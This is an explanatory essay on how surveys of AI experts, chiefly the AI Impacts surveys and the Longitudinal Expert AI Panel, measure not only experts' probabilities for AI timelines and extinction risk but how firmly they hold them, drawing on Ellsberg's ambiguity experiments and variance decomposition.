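# Measuring how unsure AI experts are of their own probabilities

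## What a single probability leaves out

Surveys of experts on artificial intelligence (AI) mostly collect dates and probabilities, such as the year in which machines will match people at most kinds of work or the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. Researchers ask experts because there is no series of past cases from which to calculate an answer. An expert may be confident in such a number or barely believe it, and researchers rarely ask which. Economists have debated uncertainty about probabilities since the 1920s, and have mostly called it ambiguity since a 1961 paper by the American decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg.

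A public dispute in September 2026 centered on one such probability. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend), publicly agreed. He put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), and added that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). He rated the risk from existing models as low and, as GDN Online noted, did not explain how later ones might kill everyone.

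Critics object to putting a percentage on the risk of human extinction from AI. The engineer Jake Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argued that stating a probability implies expertise and evidence, and that neither exists here because nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. Amanda Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, called the figure "a hunch with a percent sign". *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by the academics Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, had already argued against using such estimates in policy. Even people who give estimates concede much of this. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, whose own estimate is 10% to 20%, told CNN that anybody who gives one is "really just making a wild guess", as Herb Scribner (2026) reported in *Here's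 how AI could kill us all*.

The critics are right that the figure comes from a feeling, but it can still be informative. A long tradition in decision theory treats a probability as a degree of belief, measured by the bets a person would accept, and a feeling can be a belief in this sense. Gold allows that such numbers help people compare and revise their beliefs. But a reader cannot tell from "more than 10%" whether a week of study would move Hubinger to 2%, to 40%, or not at all. The figure is also a lower bound rather than a point probability (a single number for the chance of an event), so it fits a belief of 11% as well as one of 60%.

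Suppose that two researchers, Ana and Ben, both say 10%. Ana has read nearly everything she thinks useful and expects another week of reading to leave her between 9% and 11%. Ben has read little and expects to end the week at either 2% or 40%. If 10% is his honest estimate today, he must think he has about a 79% chance of ending at 2% and a 21% chance of ending at 40%, because 0.79 × 2% + 0.21 × 40% is about 10%. The shifts a person expects, weighted by their probabilities, have to balance in this way, or the person should already have changed their estimate. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applies the same reasoning to worry about AI, saying that people who take coming progress into account now should expect, on average, to be just as scared when the more capable systems arrive.

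Ana's figure has high resilience and Ben's has low resilience, where resilience means how little a person's probability would move on learning more. Gregory Lewis (2020), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, recommends stating both the probability and its resilience. A forecaster whose best guess is 0.37 should report 0.37 rather than "roughly 0.4", and add, for instance, that an hour's thought might change it by a factor of two. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, gives a real example of low resilience. Gowers had put off reading about the subject, partly because he feared he would come to believe something like a 30% chance of extinction within five years. When he did read about it, he learned that earlier objections had standard replies, but he was still "far too uncertain" to press any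 position on others.

### Three kinds of doubt

When the odds of an event are known, a single probability is enough to express the uncertainty about it. If an urn holds 10 red balls and 90 black ones, the chance of drawing red is 10%, and that number fully describes the uncertainty about whether the ball will be red.

A question about a quantity needs more than one number. In *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive superintelligent AI* (2025), Hinton guessed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people at all kinds of tasks, was "sometime between five and 20 years" away. Surveys try to get such answers in a stricter form called a quantile forecast, in which respondents give the values they think the quantity has a 25%, 50% or 75% chance of falling below. Hinton's range would be a quantile forecast if he had said how likely AGI was to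 arrive before each end.

A forecaster can give a wide spread of years and still know the odds. For a radioactive atom with a half-life of ten years, a physicist will put a 25% chance on decay within about 4 years, 50% within 10 and 75% within 20. That spread is about as wide as Hinton's, yet the physicist knows the distribution exactly, and no amount of study would improve it.

Ambiguity is a person's doubt about what the probability is, or what the whole distribution is, as distinct from doubt about whether or when the event will happen. A forecaster might have two models of AI progress, one that puts the halfway point at 2032 and another that puts it at 2060, and be unable to say how far to trust either. The forecaster can average them and report a single set of quantiles. Those quantiles will be wide, but so were the physicist's, so a wide spread of years is compatible with ambiguity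 but isn't evidence of it.

Comparing many forecasters' single probabilities doesn't show how unsure each forecaster is, either. A survey that collects a quantile forecast from each respondent measures both within-person uncertainty, the spread of one respondent's own distribution, and between-person disagreement, the spread of the central answers across respondents. Disagreement about AI risk is very large. Scribner lists the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99% and the AI scientist Yann LeCun at "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". That gap gives an onlooker good reason to be unsure of the odds, but Yampolskiy and LeCun may each be completely sure of their own answers.

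### Ellsberg's urns

The economist Frank Knight separated "risk", where the decision maker knows the probabilities, from "uncertainty", where the decision maker does not. According to Ivan Moscati's *Ellsberg 1961* (2024), the statistician Leonard Savage seemed to have made this distinction unnecessary by the 1950s. Savage showed that if a person's choices among bets obey seven postulates, an observer can work out a probability for every event from those choices, and the person behaves as though maximising expected utility (the value of each outcome weighted by its probability). This does not require knowing any frequencies. On this view, if Ana would rather stake a prize on rain than on sunshine, she thinks rain is more likely.

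Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* describes choices that violate those axioms. Two urns hold 100 balls each, and each ball is red or black. One urn has 50 of each color. The mix in the other is unknown and could be anything from no red balls to 100. A correct bet on the color of a drawn ball pays $100. Most people don't mind whether they bet on red or black, whichever urn the ball comes from. But most prefer to draw from the 50–50 urn when betting on red, and also when betting on black.

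No single probability is consistent with both choices. Let *p* be the probability the person assigns to drawing red from the unknown urn. Preferring the known urn for red implies that *p* is below 50%. Preferring it for black implies that 1 − *p* is below 50%, so *p* is above 50%. Averaging over the possible mixes does not explain the choices either, because someone who thinks every mix equally likely arrives at 50% for red and should then have no reason to prefer either urn.

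A one-urn version makes the conflict with Savage more direct. The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, since they know that red has a one-in-three chance. The same people often prefer a bet on "black or yellow", which they know has a two-in-three chance, to a bet on "red or yellow". The second pair of bets differs from the first only by adding the same prize for yellow to both bets. Under Savage's sure-thing principle, a payoff common to both options should not change the preference between them.

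Ellsberg collected the replies "under absolutely nonexperimental conditions", though he could point to a nearly identical experiment by the economist John Chipman with similar results. A minority preferred the unknown urn. Others, including the economists Paul Samuelson and Gérard Debreu, kept to the axioms. The paper relies most on the people who saw that their answers conflicted with the axioms, thought it over and declined to change them, a group that included Savage when he was last asked.

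In one variation that bears closely on resilience, the person first draws two balls from the unknown urn and finds one red and one black. The best estimate for red is still 50%, and most people still prefer the known urn, but they are somewhat less reluctant to bet on the unknown one, judging by the price they will pay for a draw. The evidence has therefore changed something other than the estimate. Ellsberg described it as a judgement people make after settling on an estimate, when they ask "How much do I really know about the problem?" The answer cannot enter the probability, which already reflects any evidence favouring one colour over the other. Ellsberg expected high ambiguity where information is scanty, unreliable or conflicting. His example was the results of research and development, and AI forecasting also fits the description rather well.

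Choosing the known urn reveals a person's ambiguity attitude, which is a liking or disliking for bets with unknown odds, whatever they believe about the event. This complicates using the urns to measure how unsure people are, because someone with no preference between the urns may know as little about the mix as everyone else and not mind.

### Ways of asking

The simplest method is to ask for a lower and an upper probability, either instead of a single probability or alongside it. Experts often volunteer such a range. In *Interview with Jacob Hilton on the strength of the evidence*, published by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, Hilton put the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 at 1–10%. Giving a range takes respondents almost no effort, but it can be unclear what the ends mean. Hilton's might be the lowest and highest figures he could be persuaded to accept, or only the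 ones he finds reasonable on different days. Ranges from two respondents who mean different things by the ends are not comparable. People also show overprecision, giving ranges so narrow that the truth falls outside them more often than stated. Researchers can detect this in a range of years once the event has happened. Detecting it in a probability range for a one-off event is far harder, because researchers see only whether the event happens and never observe a true probability to compare with the range.

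A second-order distribution is a probability distribution over the possible values of a probability. A respondent might put half the weight on the risk being 1% and half on its being 19%, in which case the respondent should give the average, 10%, as a point probability. In *Dissolving AI Risk*, an essay for a forecasting contest, Alex Bates calculated a best estimate of about 1.6% for the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI, but preferred to present the whole distribution, on which the risk is more likely than not below 3%. People disagree about whether the spread around a probability should affect any decision. Respondents also need to know what quantity the distribution describes. For the urn, it is the share of red balls. For extinction, "the real probability" might mean the figure they would reach after a month's work or the one an ideal panel would reach, and the two could have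 quite different spreads.

Betting tasks, which derive from Ellsberg's urn experiments, ask respondents to choose between bets instead of stating a probability. The experimenter offers a prize that depends on the event, or the same prize in a lottery with a known chance of winning, and varies that chance until the respondent finds the two equally attractive. The chance at that point is the matching probability. Suppose Ben's matching probability is 40% for drawing red from an urn with unknown odds and 40% for drawing black. The two should add up to 100%, and the missing 20 points indicate how much he dislikes the unknown odds. Researchers like to attach stakes to answers, and for point probabilities they usually use a proper scoring rule, a payment or score that is best for the respondent, on average, when the answer is truthful. Betting tasks have their own incentives, but nobody can collect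 on a bet that humanity dies out, so the tasks suit nearer events whose outcome everyone will see. They can also confuse people. RealKM's *The Ellsberg Paradox and the ambiguity and complexity of decision-making* describes a study suggesting that the task's complexity, and differences in how people understand it, may matter even more than dislike of ambiguity.

### Other reasons for a wide answer

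An expert who answers "1% to 50%" may be very unsure of the odds. But the question may have been vague, or the expert may have answered with little effort or worried about headlines. Any study that treats wide ranges as evidence of ambiguity has to account for these other explanations.

Vague wording is probably the most common problem with AI risk estimates. Scribner notes that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control. A respondent who puts extinction at 5% and loss of control at 40% could sensibly answer "5% to 40%" to a question about doom, even if they are equally sure of both numbers. The meaning of an estimate can also change when others report it. Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub* gives Hinton's 10% to 20% as the chance that AI systems "will take over", while Axios'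 *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gives the same figure as the chance that AI causes human extinction. Shendruk changed Hubinger's "within the next decade" to "by 2030". A survey can guard against these problems by specifying the event and the date and asking about each outcome separately.

Little effort is harder to spot. It often takes the form of rounding, where someone reports a convenient number, such as 5, 10 or 50, for a belief that is vaguer or slightly different. A person who says 10% may believe 8%, or 13%, or nothing so definite. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a post reproduced in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, doubts that intuitions about extinction start out as numbers, and warns that forcing them into numbers may do some harm to the mind. A wide range can also reflect little effort, since it is the answer least likely to be wrong. A control question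 with known odds would help detect this, because anyone who gives 30% to 70% for a fair coin is not reporting ambiguity.

Some experts are also cautious about being quoted. Coxon claimed that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while voicing more fear in private. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, made clear that he was not speaking for the company before he backed Coxon (Fortune, 2026). Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who had just joined its board, warned of "meaningful risk" but gave no percentage (Tom Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, 2026). A range or a vague phrase lets the speaker sound alarmed to one audience and moderate to another. Anonymity should remove some of this caution, though respondents may still hedge out of habit or for fear that admitting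 doubt will lose the public's trust. That fear may be misplaced, because the research behind AI Impacts' *Paper Summary* found that stating uncertainty in numbers lowers people's confidence in the figure but not their trust in whoever supplied it.

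## The AI Impacts surveys of AI researchers

Unlike the previous section's estimates, which individuals gave in their own words, the AI Impacts surveys put one set of questions to thousands of AI researchers, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 edition is the largest with published results, and the usual source for the claims that experts expect human-level AI by 2047 and put a 5% chance on human extinction. For that edition, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at one of six leading AI venues the year before. They offered $50 for taking part, kept the invitation vague so that it wouldn't mainly attract people worried about AI, and heard back from 2,778 people, or 15%.

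The published results give only indirect evidence of how firmly researchers held their probabilities, since they include no ratings of this. Grace and colleagues knew from earlier editions that answers depend on wording, so they wrote several versions of the important questions and gave each to a different random group. If researchers had settled opinions, the groups should give similar answers to versions that mean the same thing.

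### Two ways to ask for a date

The main question about dates was when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were to disregard whether anyone would use the machines and to assume that science continues without major disruption.

Half of the respondents, chosen at random, received fixed probabilities and estimated how many years it would take for the milestone to have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of happening, which makes their answers a quantile forecast. The other half received fixed years and estimated the chance of the milestone happening within 10, 20 and 40 years. Each person answered in one format throughout. Most other questions used 50 years instead of 40. The 40 was a mistake in an earlier edition, and the researchers kept it so that editions stayed comparable.

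In both formats, respondents give points on the same curve, which shows the chance of arrival rising year by year, but the two groups described different curves. The median answers below come from *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis of the 2023 data.

| Format | Median answers for high-level machine intelligence |
|---|---|
| Fixed probabilities | 10% after 5 years, 50% after 20 years, 90% after 50 years |
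| Fixed years | 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20 years, 50% within 40 years |

The median answer in the fixed-probabilities group was that the chance would reach 50% in 20 years. In the fixed-years group, the median answer was 30% at 20 years and 50% at 40 years. When Grace and colleagues combined all the answers within each format, the combined forecast reached 50% after 17 years with fixed probabilities and after 34 years with fixed years.

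Adamczewski also found the gap when the question was about a single job, retail salesperson, instead of all human tasks. The median answer in the fixed-years group was a 50% chance of automation by 2043, but about 85% of the fixed-probabilities group expected a 50% chance by then or sooner. Grace and colleagues had seen the same pattern in 2016 and 2022, with fixed years always producing later dates. They do not know which format is more accurate, and give the two equal weight.

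### From three answers to a curve

To combine thousands of answers in two formats, the researchers first fitted a gamma distribution, a standard type of curve for waiting times, to each person's three answers. Each curve has two parameters, a shape *k* and a scale *θ* measured in years. Its density at time *t* is proportional to *t*^(*k*−1) · e^(−*t*/*θ*), and the chance of arrival by time *t*, written F(*t*), is the area under that density from zero to *t*.

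Consider a respondent who gives the median answer to each of the fixed-probabilities questions, so 5, 20 and 50 years. The fit looks for the *k* and *θ* that make this sum as small as possible:

(F(5) − 0.10)² + (F(20) − 0.50)² + (F(50) − 0.90)²

A shape of 1 gives the same curve as radioactive decay. If that curve passes through 50% at 20 years, it gives 16% at 5 years, which is too high, and 82% at 50 years, which is too low. Raising the shape corrects both errors. The best fit has a shape of about 1.59 and a scale of about 15.5 years, and gives 9.5% at 5 years, 50.4% at 20 and 89.5% at 50. All three are within half a percentage point of the respondent's answers.

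The curve also implies answers to questions the respondent was not asked. It gives a 24% chance within 10 years and 82% within 40, while the median answers in the fixed-years group were 10% and 50%.

Next, the researchers averaged the curves by taking the mean probability of arrival by each future year. Averaging the years instead would not have made sense, because some people answered "never", which the researchers entered as 100 million years. Adamczewski calculates that the mean waiting time for a 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence is about 457,000 years, while the median is 50. The averaged curve reaches 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. It leaves out the answers of 206 people who gave lower probabilities for later years, because the chance that something has happened by a given date cannot fall as the date gets later.

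The gamma curve fits some respondents badly. It has two adjustable numbers, so it can match two of a respondent's points exactly but usually not all three. Adamczewski shows one respondent who put a 90% chance on a milestone within 150 years, where the fitted curve gives 99.98%. The median fit is acceptable, but more than 15% of the fits are extremely poor. When Adamczewski replaced the gamma with curves that pass through all three points, the average hardly moved, so the poor fits barely affect the headline year. For the width of one respondent's own distribution, the three raw answers are a better guide than the fitted curve.

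Averaging also makes it impossible to tell how uncertain each researcher is. Suppose one researcher is certain of 2030 and another is certain of 2100. Their average curve jumps to 50% in 2030 and stays there for seventy years, which looks like the forecast of someone very unsure, although neither researcher has any doubt. Something similar happened in the answers about automating all jobs. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one big cluster of respondents with probabilities near zero and another with probabilities near one.

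The 95% confidence interval on the charts that Grace and colleagues published shows only how precisely the survey estimates the average curve, though a casual reader could mistake it for the experts' own uncertainty. The interval was narrower in 2023 than in 2022 because more people answered, not because they agreed more. Adamczewski says a band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the entire plot, and prefers to show the middle half of respondents, who gave probabilities of full automation by 2048 ranging from 1% to 60%. This range is a good measure of how much respondents disagree with each other.

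### Every task or every job

Some respondents were instead asked about "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Like the question about tasks, this one concerned feasibility. Since an occupation is more or less a set of tasks, machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. The average forecast nonetheless put a 50% chance on full automation of labor by 2116, 69 years after the 2047 date for high-level machine intelligence. The gap was also more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

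Grace and colleagues do not know why respondents gave later dates for occupations than for tasks. The word "occupation" may, by itself, make people imagine slower change. But the two questions also differed in context. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue undisrupted. Before the question about occupations, respondents estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then named a job they thought would be among the last to go. Thinking of a job that is hard to automate may have led them to give a later date for all occupations. In the paper's preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) add that people may count physical work when they think of occupations and forget it when they think of tasks, or may have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, although they were told not to.

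Under several of these explanations, respondents were answering about different events. Someone could be quite sure that machines will manage every task on a computer by 2045 and equally sure that no machine will replace a plumber before 2110. The 69 years would then measure the time between two milestones rather than doubt. The gap between the fixed-year and fixed-probability answers is better evidence of doubt, because both groups read the same definition of high-level machine intelligence and their answers still differed by 17 years.

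Adamczewski takes a more practical approach and merges the two questions into one forecast, in which the median respondent gives 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103. The merged forecast is meant to stop readers from picking one question's date and ignoring the other's. Of seven articles that cited either date, six reported only the earlier one, for tasks, and none reported only the later one. Merging prevents this selective reporting, but it also hides how heavily the answer depended on the question.

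Researchers may also underestimate how much they disagree. When asked how much their views on the timing of high-level machine intelligence differed from the typical AI researcher's, 44% of respondents said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot". People who believe their colleagues agree with them have less reason to doubt their own view, so some respondents may have been more confident in their dates than they would have been after seeing the others' answers.

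### The chance of extinction

Respondents gave only a single probability for extinction. Each received one of three versions of the question, all about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Grace and colleagues report these results in the preprint. The interquartile range is the difference between the answers a quarter and three quarters of the way up the sorted list.

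| Version of the question | Answers | Median | Mean | Standard deviation | Interquartile range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 23 points | 19 points |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 26 points | 29 points |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 22.2 points | 19.9 points |

The means are two or three times the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. On the general version of the question, a quarter of respondents said 19% or more. All of this spread comes from differences between respondents.

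The version about control had the highest median answer, 10%, compared with 5% for the version about AI advances in general. These answers are inconsistent, because losing control of AI is one way in which AI advances could cause extinction, so its probability cannot be higher than the probability for AI advances in general. Different people answered the two versions, so no individual contradicted themselves. But random groups of this size should have similar beliefs, so the gap suggests that the phrase about control brought a vivid scenario to mind and raised the answers.

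Almost everyone also answered a broader question, which asked them to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was again 5%, but the mean was 9%, lower than the means in the table. If anything, it should have been higher, because the question assumed the technology would arrive and its worst category covered more than extinction. Having to divide 100% among five outcomes may have discouraged some people from answering 40% or 50%.

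All but one of these medians are 5%, and the other is 10%. Both values are typical of rounded answers. Grace and colleagues have put the anonymised answers online, so anyone can count what share are multiples of five.

It is also unclear how much of the 5% is about extinction, which Grace's *FAQ* (2025) lists among the survey's main weaknesses. Some respondents mentioned other catastrophes in their written comments, and AI researchers often seem more worried about those than about extinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* includes a sharper objection, that the framing of the question is part of the problem.

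Grace answers the suspicion that the 5% comes from activists. The median was also 5% among respondents who had given the social effects of smarter-than-human machines little or very little thought. The lowest option on that scale came with the example "I can't remember thinking about this." The matching medians make it unlikely that activists produced the number, but they also mean that people who had barely considered the subject gave the same figure as the whole sample. In the preprint, those who had thought about it a lot or a great deal gave a median of 9%, which isn't much higher. The two groups probably differ much more in resilience than in their answers, but the survey recorded only the answers.

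Grace and colleagues describe respondents as expressing "substantial uncertainty" about the long-run effects of AI. They cite the 48% of respondents who thought good outcomes more likely than bad but still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, and the 59% of pessimists who gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance. These answers show that respondents were unsure what will happen, but not how unsure they were of their own probabilities.

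### When the answer is "one in X"

The largest known effect of format on an extinction estimate comes from a different project, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Ezra Karger and colleagues ran in 2022. Its main participants were subject experts and superforecasters, who have a strong record of predicting events. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave a 3% chance.

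Karger and colleagues also surveyed members of the public, all college graduates. When the researchers asked for a percentage in the ordinary way, the median extinction risk was 5%, the same figure that AI researchers keep giving. When they instead showed people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X", the median was about 1 in 15 million, lower by a factor of 750,000.

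The new format changed two things at once. It asked for answers as "1 in X", which makes tiny probabilities easy to express, since adding a zero takes no more effort than choosing between 3% and 4%. It also included the lightning example, which gives people a sense of scale but also anchors them. Anyone who thinks extinction must be less likely than being struck by lightning will start below 1 in 300,000 and go down. We can't tell from the result which answer is nearer the truth, or even nearer to what people believed beforehand. Most of them probably had no particular number in mind and made one up with the help of the format they were given.

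Grace argues that AI researchers' answers are not an artefact of this kind. A researcher whose real guess is 0.0001% but who feels obliged to give a whole number would write 0% or 1%, and is unlikely to write 5%. Many respondents also gave 10% or 50%, which are very unlikely to be distorted versions of tiny estimates. Grace knows of only one study that has found the effect. Grace also notes that if a few reminders of rare events could shrink an estimate so much, people who had thought longer about AI risk should give lower figures, but they give similar or somewhat higher ones. Grace and colleagues concede in the preprint that this comparison is hard to interpret, because worry may have led those people to think about the subject.

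These arguments make it unlikely that most AI researchers who wrote 5% meant one in a million. But we can't infer from them what the same researchers would write after reading about lightning. Quantitative training may make the researchers less prone to such effects, as Grace and colleagues suggest, but it didn't prevent the 17-year gap between the two question formats for dates.

### What a change of wording can measure

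Someone torn between a fast and a slow model of AI progress is probably sensitive to wording. A question about the chance "within ten years" might bring the slow model to mind, while a question about when the chance reaches 10% might bring up the fast one. The two answers would then differ even if the person answered both questions carefully. Adamczewski notes that purists might describe expert opinion in this survey as "undefined or unstable" instead of saying that experts disagree. On this reading, the wording effects come from ambiguity.

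The 17-year gap between formats is a poor measure of how unsure each researcher is, because each respondent saw only one format. It could arise because the format moderately sways everybody, or because it sways a third of them enormously and the rest not at all. We can't tell from the data which respondents were swayed, and a difference between two group averages can't be converted into a probability range for any one person.

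Sensitivity to format can also occur without ambiguity. A physicist asked on the spot for the chance that an atom with a ten-year half-life decays within 15 years may say 75% when the answer is 65%, because they have converted a firm belief into a percentage incorrectly. The wording test can also miss ambiguity, since a person who says 50% whenever they have no idea will say it in every format.

Asking the same people in both formats, some weeks apart, would at least show how much each person's answer changes. Grace and colleagues gave each person only one format to avoid confusion, which was sensible for a survey about average opinion but rules out this test.

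Changes between editions have the same limitation. The halfway date for high-level machine intelligence moved by one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then from 2060 to 2047 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. A 13-year shift in about 14 months looks like low resilience, but ChatGPT appeared in between, and even a well-grounded forecast should change after important news. The two surveys also had mostly different respondents, since the researchers invited authors from two venues in 2022 and six in 2023.

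### Newer surveys

Grace wrote in 2025 that AI Impacts had carried out the 2024 survey, that results were coming soon, and that the editions were very similar. The 2024 answers should therefore allow the same comparisons between wordings.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) describes a Delphi study, in which a panel answers the same questions over several rounds. A team from the University of Queensland and MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, surveyed 272 experts from industry, academia, government and the community. The experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. According to the abstract, they rated the probability and severity of harm, who is vulnerable, who is responsible and how concerned to be overall. The abstract doesn't list confidence in the ratings or a range around each probability.

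According to the team's summary, *New paper prioritizing risks from AI*, the experts judged that if things continue as they are, 18 of the 24 risks each have a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. A catastrophe here means more than a million deaths, financial losses above $100 billion, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation, so a single bad financial crash could qualify. These chances are higher than the median of 5% for extinction with no time limit, but a catastrophe is a much lower bar than extinction.

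A Delphi study could provide evidence of resilience without asking experts about it directly. Panelists usually see a summary of the group's answers before they answer again, so how much each expert's estimate changes between rounds shows how readily they give up their first one. An expert who goes from 10% to 30% after learning what others think either held the 10% loosely or deferred to the majority. Unlike the wording tests, a Delphi study would compare answers from the same person.

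Other surveys ask about attitudes rather than probabilities. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (Karanam) answers no, based on a University College London survey of more than 4,000 researchers. That need not conflict with the AI Impacts results, since a person can write 5% and still not trust the number enough to worry about it. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, about 35% had said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, but the two questions are too different for the figures to show a trend. Researchers could favour slowing down at almost any probability of catastrophe,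 either because the risk seems high to them or because they have no idea how high it is.

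## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and plans to run it for at least three years. LEAP surveys the same experts about once a month, so it can follow each expert's views over time, unlike the AI Impacts survey, which questions mostly different people in each edition. On many LEAP questions, the experts give a range as well as a best guess, so the institute can compare how unsure each expert is with how much the experts disagree.

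*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on the first three monthly surveys, or waves. The researchers looked for experts whom a government might consult, and 339 completed at least one wave: 119 people working on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. Among the experts who responded, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk, compared with 14% of those invited. Weighting the answers to correct for this and similar imbalances barely changes the results.

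### Ranges for quantities, single numbers for events

Each wave has five or six forecasting questions, and experts write out the reasons for their answers. They earn about $167 per survey, more than three times what AI Impacts offered, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on each one.

For a quantity, such as the share of American electricity that AI will use in 2030, experts usually give their 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, though on a few questions they give only a best guess. For a yes-or-no event, they give one probability.

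The institute also offers prizes for accuracy, using proper scoring rules. Suppose an expert gives 9% as the 25th percentile of some quantity. If the true value is 5%, the estimate is four points too high and the penalty is three-quarters of the miss, or 3. If the true value is 13%, the estimate is four points too low and the penalty is a quarter of the miss, or 1. Because the penalty for overshooting is three times as large, the expert does best by giving a value they think has a 75% chance of being too low, which is the 25th percentile. Murphy and colleagues caution that large prizes for the top performers can tempt people to give more extreme forecasts than they believe.

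For a yes-or-no event, the penalty is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An expert who is sure the chance is 10% does best by answering 10%, with an expected penalty of 0.09. The same is true of an expert who thinks the chance is equally likely to be 1% or 19%. The prize therefore gives experts a reason to report their probability honestly, but not to report how firmly they hold it.

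### Splitting the spread in two

Experts in the third wave forecast the share of American work hours that will be done with help from generative AI in 2030. The median forecast was 18%, up from about 4% in late 2024. A quarter of experts gave a central estimate of 9% or less, and a quarter gave 30% or more. Individual experts' own uncertainty was about as wide as this spread between experts. The median expert's 25th percentile was 9%, and the median expert's 75th percentile was 28%.

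To combine the two kinds of spread, the researchers first fit a curve to each expert's three numbers. For a percentage they use a beta distribution, a flexible curve that stays between 0% and 100%. For a quantity with a limit on only one side, such as dollars invested, they use a gamma distribution, as Grace and colleagues did for dates. In each case they choose the curve whose percentiles are closest to the expert's.

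Next, they average the curves, giving each expert the weight described above. Statisticians call the result a linear pool. It is the distribution you would get by repeatedly picking an expert at random and then picking a value at random from that expert's curve. For work hours in 2030, the middle half of the pool runs from 7.3% to 34.6%. This is wider than a typical expert's range and wider than the spread of the central estimates, because it includes both each expert's uncertainty and the disagreement among experts. Murphy and colleagues note that such a pool is not necessarily the most accurate way to combine forecasts. The pool won't be well calibrated even if every expert is.

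The last step uses the law of total variance. Let *Y* be the share of work hours and *I* the randomly picked expert. Then:

Var(*Y*) = E[Var(*Y* | *I*)] + Var(E[*Y* | *I*])

The first term on the right is the average of the experts' own variances, which is within-person uncertainty. The second is the variance of their mean forecasts, which is between-person disagreement.

Suppose the panel consists only of Ana, who expects 10% with a standard deviation of 5 points, and Ben, who expects 30% with a standard deviation of 15 points. Their variances are 25 and 225, which average 125. Their means each lie 10 points from the overall mean of 20%, so the variance between them is 100. The total variance is 225, with 56% from within-person uncertainty and 44% from disagreement.

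The panel's pooled forecast for 2030 has a standard deviation of 22 points. Within-person uncertainty accounts for 53% of the variance and disagreement between experts for 47%, equivalent to standard deviations of about 16 and 15 points. For 2025, the pooled standard deviation is only 5.7 points, and within-person uncertainty accounts for 65% of the variance. Both kinds of spread grow as the forecast date moves further away, but disagreement grows faster.

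The split varies by subject, as some of the other results from Murphy and colleagues show:

| Quantity | Middle half of the pool | Within-person uncertainty | Between-person disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted share of work hours, 2030 | 7.3% to 34.6% | 53% | 47% |
| Driverless share of ride-hailing trips, 2030 | 6.9% to 46.2% | 53% | 47% |
| AI-discovered share of new drug sales, 2030 | 2.4% to 15.7% | 41% | 59% |
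| AI-discovered share of new drug sales, 2040 | 8.4% to 53.8% | 48% | 52% |

Across all questions on which experts could give ranges, each expert's own uncertainty accounts for 49% of the variance and disagreement between experts for 51%. A survey that collects only a central estimate from each person therefore misses about half the variance in what experts expect. This is probably the panel's most useful result for anyone designing a survey on AI.

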